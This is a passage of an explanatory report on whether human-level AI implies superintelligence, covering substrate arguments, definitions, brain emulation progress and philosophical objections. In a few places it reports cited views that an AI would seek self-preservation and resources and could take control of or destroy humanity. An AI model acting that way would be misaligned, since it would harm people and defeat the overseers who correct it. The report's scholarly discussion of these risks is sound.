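# Does human-level AI imply AI far beyond human ability? The arguments from computational substrate

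## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Human-level AI is about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is far better than people at almost all of them. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the early 1950s about whether the first would lead to the second. One line of argument that it would starts from the substrate, the physical material that carries out the thinking. Brains and computers are both physical systems that process information. If the processing is what matters for intelligence, and the human brain is not the best possible processor, then machines that match people should be able to surpass them.

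Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk of 2016, put this into a few sentences for a general audience. Harris is a neuroscientist and philosopher, and he told his listeners that anyone who doubts superintelligence must find something wrong with one of three assumptions. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
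2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. People do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.
4. Therefore, unless something interrupts the work, people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves.

Harris regards premise 1 as close to established, since brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly. He hedges premise 3 with "likely". The premises don't specify how fast improvement will continue (premise 2) or how long it would take to cross the range above human intelligence (premise 3), so all three could be true whether superintelligence came in 2030 or 2900. Harris accepts this and holds that the pace makes no difference to his conclusion.

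Premise 2 is a forecast of what people will do. Harris defends it by asking what could stop them, and his examples are disasters on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. But people could also decide to stop, so the premise depends on politics as well as engineering. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law to halt such work.

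### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

The conclusion is much older than the talk. Alan Turing (1951) reached it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written for a BBC radio discussion programme. He spent most of the piece on how a machine might learn, and only in the last paragraph did he assume that such machines were possible and consider the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to take control at some stage. Turing added the step from equality to superiority, but he did not calculate how long it would take.

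I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The machine in his definition is already far above every human, so anyone who starts from human-level AI needs a further argument for how it would become ultraintelligent. Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks such predictions, lists this one as wrong, but his reasoning about machine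 design does not depend on the date.

Turing wanted to build something like pleasure and pain into his learning machine, but he did not ask what goals machines more capable than us would have. Good touched on the question only briefly, with the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Harris made a similar argument in his talk two years later, comparing the machines to builders who destroy an anthill on their site without any malice towards the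 ants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then tied the argument to current methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that a superintelligence built with anything like those methods would kill everyone on Earth. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), gives the core claim as that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it unless something unusual happens. A reviewer for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, calls the central thesis unproven. The reviewer leaves open how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, but does not list whether such a system can exist as an open question.

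### How far apart are the two levels?

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. He doesn't specify which humans he means or how much counts as greatly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, defines both human-level AI and superintelligence more precisely. For the first, it uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), as many writers do, and defines it as performance at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

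Genewein and colleagues set their upper mark at artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because otherwise the human team could, in principle, first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. A single ASI may itself consist of millions of running copies, so the comparison is between two organisations.

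The distance between human-level AI and superintelligence depends heavily on which definitions a writer uses. A system could, for example, perform as well as a competent specialist in every field, including oncology, tax law, bridge design and Sanskrit. The median person can do none of these, and no living person can do them all. If Bostrom's "humans" are typical people, this system greatly exceeds them in nearly every field and is already a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a system that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". This one falls a little short of their standard because the best oncologist and the best engineer still outperform it. It falls far short of the DeepMind standard, which requires a system to do better on one problem in about a year than 20,000 experts working for ten years, a total of 200,000 years of expert labour. Genewein and colleagues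 place expert-level systems of this kind between their two levels, and say that one could arguably call them a form of superintelligence too.

So two writers may expect exactly the same machines even if one says superintelligence is a short step beyond human-level AI and the other says it is a very long one. The first thing to check in their claims about the gap is what level of ability each one calls superintelligence.

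### Has the first milestone already gone by?

It is just as hard to say what counts as human-level AI. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that machines have already reached that level. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across fields and depth within them, but not perfection or universal mastery, because no individual person has either.

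Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In March 2025, researchers at the same university found that people in a Turing test mistook OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have passed the first two tiers and that few people would pass the third. Chen thinks much of the resistance to their conclusion comes from confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

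In the most detailed reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute both the evidence and the definition. They argue that AGI has always meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that good marks on benchmarks (standard test sets) do not establish this. They recall an experiment in which pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, then sorted new photographs correctly. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. They also cite a comparison in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

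That last finding is the strongest part of the reply. If AI is judged by its performance, reaching the same verdict by a different route does not count against it, but failing to notice that it lacks the evidence does. Other parts of the reply are now weaker. Its estimates of how few workplace tasks AI can do come from 2023 papers, which predate the models in dispute. It also discounts AI's results on isolated open problems in mathematics as fast recombination of known techniques. Genewein and colleagues, writing later, list an AI-made proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch. They also think current models are not yet general enough for AGI, though already superhuman in many respects.

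Other objections would stand however well AI performed. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues define intelligence so broadly that a mere simulation of it would qualify. He compares computers to stage magicians, who can refine their tricks without getting any closer to real magic. Computers, he argues, only imitate forming concepts and drawing inferences. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues more narrowly that statistical prediction of the next piece of text already explains what language models do, so nobody needs to add understanding to the explanation. Vannacci does not rule out AGI in principle. Both objections concern whether the machine really thinks or understands. Neither settles how far its abilities could go, because a machine that designed better machines than any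 engineer would have the same effects whatever the process was called.

If Chen and colleagues are right, the question in this report's title is about AI systems that people already use and what further work on them will bring.

### Four readings of "implies"

Harris said he suspected that some listeners doubted whether superintelligent AI was "possible, much less inevitable", and he answered both doubts with the same three assumptions. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, presents the assumptions only as grounds for the inevitability of superintelligence. Possibility and inevitability are different claims, and the claim that human-level AI "implies" superintelligence can be read in at least four ways.

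| Reading | What it claims | What it needs besides human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Some machine could be far better than people | Human ability lies well below what a physical machine can reach |
| Arrives together | The first human-level system is already superintelligent | Speed, memory, copying and the like are enough to clear the upper mark at once |
| Follows after further work | Later systems become superintelligent | People keep working, their methods still have room to improve, and the gains do not fade too early |
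| Near in time | Superintelligence comes within some stated number of years | An estimate of the distance left and of the rate of progress |

The first reading needs only premises 1 and 3. Harris's own conclusion is the third reading, which does not follow from his premises. Suppose that superintelligence lies 30 points above the human level on some scale, that machines gain 10 points in the first year after reaching that level, and that each later year brings half the gain of the year before. The machines improve every year forever, but their total gain never reaches 20 points. Premises 2 and 3 are then true and the conclusion is false. The argument needs an extra premise to rule out such cases. David Chalmers's more formal version includes one, that the method which produces human-level AI is extendible, meaning that people can improve it to make more intelligent systems. Genewein and colleagues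 think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, because the advantages of digital machines grow with computing power. They leave open whether diminishing returns or hard limits will stop progress at some higher level.

The second reading depends most on the definitions. If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI has arrived without superintelligence, and the second reading is false. If AGI is still to come, as the stricter view holds, a weaker version of the second reading looks likely. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because present models already are. Harris tries to derive the whole of the second reading from speed alone, using the example of a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the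 philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow skill to human level to superintelligence. She describes "savant" systems, far above people in some applications and far below them in others, which might never pass through a stage that could be called human-level.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on which reading is true. Harris fears machines so much more competent than people that even a slight divergence between their goals and ours could destroy us. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of claim about superintelligence. A permanent ceiling at the human level would remove the large gap in ability that both warnings depend on, but it would not make AI harmless, because an owner could run very many copies of a human-level system. If the second reading is true, people will have no time to study human-level systems before they face something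 they may be unable to check. If the third is true, they will have some time, and the amount will limit how much testing and lawmaking they can do.

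## Why think that intelligence could run on a computer?

The first premise of Harris's argument is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. An abacus is about the simplest thing that processes information. Suppose a shopkeeper adds 6 and 7 on an abacus with ten beads on each wire. She slides six beads across the bottom wire, then starts to add seven more. After four of the seven, the wire is full, so she slides all ten beads back and moves one bead across the wire above to stand for ten. She then slides the remaining three across the bottom wire. The one bead on the upper wire and three on the lower wire stand for 13.

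Some computers of the 1940s, such as Konrad Zuse's Z3, added numbers with relays, which are switches opened and closed by an electric current. They worked in binary, where the columns are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 from right to left, and a closed switch can stand for 1 and an open one for 0. In binary, 6 is 110 and 7 is 111. Adding them starts in the right-hand column, where 0 and 1 make 1. In the next column, 1 and 1 make 0, carry 1. In the last, 1, 1 and the carried 1 make 1, carry 1. The answer is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. A modern chip can follow the same steps with high and low voltages in place of closed and open switches.

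Adding machines can be built with beads, switches or voltages, which have little in common physically. They all count as adding machines because of how their states correspond to numbers. If N(s) is the number that a state s stands for, then a device adds if, whenever it starts with states a and b, it finishes in a state c for which N(c) = N(a) + N(b).

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, extends this picture to the whole mind. He describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that stand in systematic relations to the world, to mathematical and logical truths, and to each other. He describes reasoning as physical operations that change those patterns while preserving the relations, and purpose as a process that compares the current state with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. Pinker thinks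 that AI systems vindicate this view of intelligence, but a working system shows only that information processing is enough for the things that system can do.

Pinker accepts Harris's first premise but rejects his view of what comes next. He thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single boundless quantity, because solving different problems takes different kinds of knowledge.

### One machine for every procedure

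An adding circuit can only add. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing described a more general device, an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. He showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols, then designed a single "universal" machine that could take any such string as input and carry out the steps of the machine it described. Today's computers are universal in the same sense, apart from their limited memory, so giving one a new ability usually takes only a new program.

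The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules without ingenuity, given enough paper and time. Alonzo Church, an American logician, had reached an equivalent claim by a different method. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but the many attempts to make that idea exact have all produced the same set of calculations.

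Turing's thesis is about rule-following, so it applies to brains only if thinking is rule-following of that kind. The substrate argument needs the stronger claim that a computer can simulate any finite physical process as closely as anyone likes. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of this claim in 1985, in a paper on quantum computers. The philosopher Jack Copeland has complained that writers often credit Turing with the physical claim when he argued only for the one about rule-following. If some process in nature depended on a quantity that no Turing machine can calculate, the physical claim would be false, but Turing's thesis could still be true. Physicists have found no such process so far, and they routinely use computers to approximate the laws they know.

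The physical claim also puts no limit on the computing resources a simulation might need. An ordinary computer generally needs about 2ⁿ numbers to store the exact state of n two-state quantum particles. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will simulate a brain by tracking its particles this way, so anyone who hopes to simulate one is betting that most of the physical detail makes no difference to how it thinks.

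### Does the material matter?

Hilary Putnam's *Psychological Predicates* (1967) makes the best-known philosophical case for that bet. Putnam thought that a mental state such as pain is probably a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain makes the creature want the injury to stop. Many philosophers of the time instead identified pain with a particular state of the brain. But an octopus can presumably feel pain too, although its nervous system is very different from ours. If pain were one physical state, mammals, reptiles and molluscs would all have to share it, as would any intelligent creature on another planet that felt pain. Putnam's view is called functionalism, and the claim that different physical systems can have the same mental state is called multiple realisability. Substrate independence applies this idea to intelligence, which on this view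 depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam described pain loosely enough for an octopus and a person to share it, but described brains so finely that the two could not share a brain state. They argued that if brains are described just as loosely, they match too, and neuroscientists do compare brain areas across species. The objection weakens the octopus as an example, but it leaves open whether something other than a nervous system could do the same job.

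Putnam later turned against functionalism. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that its notion of computation is far too loose, because with enough freedom in choosing what each physical state stands for, one can describe any ordinary object as running any program. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and someone could label them "6", "7" and "13" afterwards. Chalmers replied in 1996 that to run a program, a system must also be such that it would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. An abacus used to add 6 and 7 would have given 14 if the user had entered 6 and 8 instead, but the labels on the rock provide no answer for that second sum.

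Harris's conclusion is about ability, so he needs only a weaker claim than functionalism: that a machine with the right organisation could do what people do.

### Two arguments that people could build it

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers two arguments that such a machine will exist. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to human-level AI as defined above. He calls the first one the emulation argument:

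1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A machine here means a complex system, such as a heart or a kidney, whose parts interact according to laws. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as war, lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

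Chalmers gives two reasons to think people will be able to emulate the brain. The first is the physical claim about simulation, but the calculation about 300 particles shows that this claim alone cannot establish that an emulation will arrive within centuries, or ever. The timing rests on his second reason, that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and he sees no limit to their progress. Roger Penrose denies that a computer could emulate human thought, and John Searle denies that emulating a brain would be enough to give a computer a mind. Chalmers avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

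His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or any intelligence to start with, so people who can plan ought to be able to produce it much faster. Engineering gives this inference only mixed support. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built one that repairs its own wings or reproduces. One could also object, as Chalmers notes, that evolution might have needed a history too complex for anyone to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck.

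In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. This is hard to judge because of a selection effect, since wherever evolution failed to produce intelligence, nobody is there to notice. Suppose the universe has 10²² planets suitable for life. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, there will be 10²¹ intelligent species, and if it evolves on one in 10²⁰, there will be about a hundred. In both cases, every species that asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

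Whether our existence is then evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers that actually exist. Both hypotheses then predict what we see equally well, so our existence is almost no evidence either way. Under the rival self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which raises the odds of the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁹.

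Shulman and Bostrom found some evidence that does not depend on choosing between these rules. The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence in our own ancestry, but not in other lineages. Crows and octopuses also solve difficult problems, and the octopus's ancestors split from ours more than half a billion years ago. If evolution reached that level of ability several times on one planet, it probably did not need extraordinary luck to do so. But human language and science appeared only once, so the step from that level to ours could still have required such luck.

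Even if human-level intelligence evolved through extreme luck, human beings prove that matter can be organised to produce it. The selection effect bears instead on how hard AI will be to build, and so on Chalmers's claim that it will arrive "before long".

### How far has brain emulation come?

The emulation argument is partly a forecast, and 16 years of research now bear on it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard than Chalmers did. It calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's output, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would recall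 the memory or report that it had none.

An emulation first needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, use software to trace the neurons from slice to slice, and then correct the software's mistakes by hand. The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What simulations reproduce |
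|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; corrections unfinished in 2025 | Holding position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain with its nerve cord | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
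| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | No particular brain; only trial runs at near-human scale |

The newest of these maps, of the male fly, was published in September 2026 and covers about 166,000 neurons. It is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

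Simulation based on a complete map has also gone furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold, and all the neurons have identical settings. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses (contact points) on the map multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. Its sign is positive or negative depending on the chemical the neuron probably releases. The team adjusted the constant until activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron about as strongly as expected. They then compared the model with experiments on feeding and grooming in real flies, and 91% of 164 predictions were right. This figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, so it is not an independent assessment, but it is still impressive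 for a model with a single adjustable number.

Shiu's simulation of the fly brain may be a poor guide to larger brains. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains are wired much alike and that this wiring largely determines their behavior, while in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. The wiring map also leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Unlike real neurons, the simulated ones are silent until someone stimulates them.

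In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain to a simulated body that walks, feeds and grooms. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) called this a biological brain running in silicon. It also says that only a few output neurons steer the body. Some control turning, one sets forward speed and another extends the mouthparts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was based on Shiu's published work and that Eon had not yet released the link to the body, which was the new part. After the male fly map came out, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing video games. The maker of one admitted that his fly had been overtrained on one piece of music and could not play others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that making an intact connectome run the whole loop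 from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

A connectome, or map of a brain's wiring, can leave out much of what is needed to simulate the brain, as work on the roundworm shows. Scientists published the worm's first connectome in 1986, but the best simulation of the worm in its environment, BAAIWorm (2024), models only 136 of its roughly 300 neurons and one kind of movement. Because nobody has measured the strengths of most of the connections, its builders adjusted them until the model's activity resembled recordings. Other researchers stimulated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which of these biological details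 an emulation needs.

Mapping a mammal's brain would also be expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. Better software could greatly reduce these costs.

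A map would still not show what the neurons do. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record them all at the necessary speed. They hope instead to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that emulating a human brain is a question of when, not if, though it is probably a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists helped write the report that the article describes. Earlier work in this field has achieved less than people hoped. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with a budget of roughly €1 billion. According to the website of the State of Brain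 Emulation Report 2025 (2025), the work produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

Slow progress on emulation is evidence against the forecast in Chalmers's argument, but hardly any evidence against Harris's first premise. Chalmers also listed machine learning as a route to human-level AI, and companies used it to make the language models that Chen and colleagues already consider human-level. If Harris's premise is true, some computer could do whatever a human brain does, but that computer might need more energy than the Earth can supply, and people might take ten thousand years to work out its program.

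## Could something about living brains keep computers from matching them?

Computer scientists know of tasks that no computer can perform. The most famous example is the halting problem, which grew out of Turing's 1936 paper. No program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) holds that to show that some part of human thinking is beyond computers, one would need a proof of the same kind. Leaving physical limits aside, he argues that no such proof has been generally accepted, so there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI must fall short of people.

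Critics have nevertheless claimed to have mathematical proofs at least three times. Others have pointed to consciousness or energy instead.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F that contains ordinary arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F could prove G, F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which makes G true.

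The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this against the idea that minds are machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that some computer program could establish exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The truths that the program establishes are the theorems of some formal system F.
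3. F cannot prove its own Gödel statement G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish a truth that the program cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The problem is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is, by hypothesis, all of the mathematician's own reasoning about arithmetic, and by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if people are such systems, they can't prove their own consistency either. Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

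The history of mathematics also inspires little confidence that human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical laws. In 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was already at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the laws led to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that people correct such mistakes when they find them, but a program could do that too.

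The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can correctly assert it, but we can't infer from this whether Lucas is cleverer than they are.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to repair the argument. He asked the mathematician to assume that her methods are sound, meaning that they never lead to a falsehood, and that she is F. Adding "I am F" to F gives a stronger system, F′. Since she takes herself to be sound, she infers that F′ is sound and that its Gödel statement is true. Yet F′ contains everything she has to reason with, and it can't prove that statement. Penrose concluded that "I am F" must be false. In a review of the book, Chalmers instead blamed the assumption of soundness, arguing that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not it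 is a computer. In his later reply to critics of his work on superintelligence, he still held that arguments from Gödel fail.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, some process in the brain would have to do what no Turing machine can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains why most physicists doubt that such a process exists. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, given enough time. Penrose rejects the first step because he thinks that quantum mechanics is incomplete and that the brain uses undiscovered physics. His conclusion therefore requires a fundamental change in physics as well as a sound version of the argument.

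Selmer Bringsjord believes that human minds are more powerful than Turing machines. Chalmers replies that even if brains use natural processes that no Turing machine can imitate, engineers might be able to build those processes into an artificial system, so the objection would count only against computers of the present kind. He adds that being able to compute more functions isn't what we ordinarily mean by being more intelligent. A Turing machine may be able to imitate a mouse, an ape and Einstein, though they differ greatly in intelligence.

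### Does a machine have to understand?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to match the shapes and choose which ones to pass back, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

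Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this exchange for more than forty years.

Whether Searle's room understands Chinese hardly matters to the question of ability. Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants the room every ability that shows in its answers. If the questions were about bridge design, the people outside would get designs for bridges that stand up.

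Searle thought his argument should reassure anyone worried about superintelligence. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he wrote that computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives, so there is no danger of a malicious machine setting out to destroy us. But by Searle's standard, a chess program has no real desire to win, and it still beats nearly everyone who plays it. Bostrom's argument needs a machine that reliably chooses actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not the machine feels anything about that outcome.

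Chalmers, who measures intelligence by behaviour, similarly argued in 2010 that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. In answer to later critics, he adds that even if intelligence means understanding, brains understand, so if people can emulate a brain, they have reason to expect the emulation to understand too. Searle would deny that it does, but the reply about behaviour works even if Searle was right.

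Other critics told Chalmers that human intelligence depends on having a body and a culture. He thinks engineers could supply both, either by building robots that live among other intelligent systems or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain. That would take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth revives Searle's position in a more biological form, arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains constantly predict and regulate the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and Seth thinks that feeling arises from this regulation, which keeps the body alive. He also doubts that what a neuron computes can be separated from what it is, because its firing is closely tied to its metabolism. If so, a program that copied only the pattern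 of firing would leave out something that consciousness needs.

Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and his argument is about consciousness. A computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, and on his view a computer model of a brain may feel nothing. But some products are the same whether or not a living thing made them. Rapaport's example is a computer that writes music in the style of Bach. It doesn't merely simulate writing music, because it produces a new piece that someone can play. A proof or a drug design is like the music in this respect.

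One could still argue that consciousness matters to ability because some tasks can't be done without it. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects they say they can't see, but they seldom use this information unless someone prompts them. Conscious sight may therefore be what lets other people act on what they see without prompting. But that would be a fact about human brains. It would limit machines only if nothing unconscious could do the same job, and robot vacuum cleaners already steer round furniture without being prompted.

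### Energy

Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues against substrate independence without mentioning consciousness. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he reasons that processing information in the real world takes energy, and that energy depends on materials, so thinking depends on materials too. Brains had to evolve with limited energy, and computer engineers now build "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate some features of neurons, partly to save power. Thagard thinks that people who use substrate independence to argue that AI is feasible have ignored these energy requirements.

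Whether Thagard is right depends on what substrate independence means. Putnam once wrote that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter, and Thagard has a good case against that. But his premises don't rule out the more modest claim that at least one material besides living tissue will do, just as every car's need for a source of energy doesn't mean that every car needs petrol.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the material can matter in practice. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Suppose each passes one signal a second and nothing else in the brain affects thinking. If eight billion people with abacuses each worked out one signal a second, they would need 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, to reproduce one second of brain activity. If the pattern is what matters, they would be carrying out the same thinking as the brain, but they would need about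 a day and a half to produce a reply that takes a person ten seconds, and would be far too slow for physical tasks such as catching a ball.

So energy and speed determine which materials are useful for which tasks. Engineers can push against these limits. The neuromorphic chips are a small example, since they are generally made of silicon like other chips but save power through a different design. An animal has to live on the food it can find, whereas the owner of a data centre can buy more electricity. Today's computers use far more power than a brain for many tasks, which makes machine intelligence expensive. If the price stayed high enough, human-level systems could remain rare, but they wouldn't be less able.

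### Too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capability of the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, which together form a complex dynamic system. They argue that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer.

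They call a system complex if its parts and their interactions keep changing, its past has lasting effects, and its range of possible states isn't fixed in advance. Having many parts isn't enough. The weather and conversations are examples. By contrast, the planets keep obeying the same equations, so astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead.

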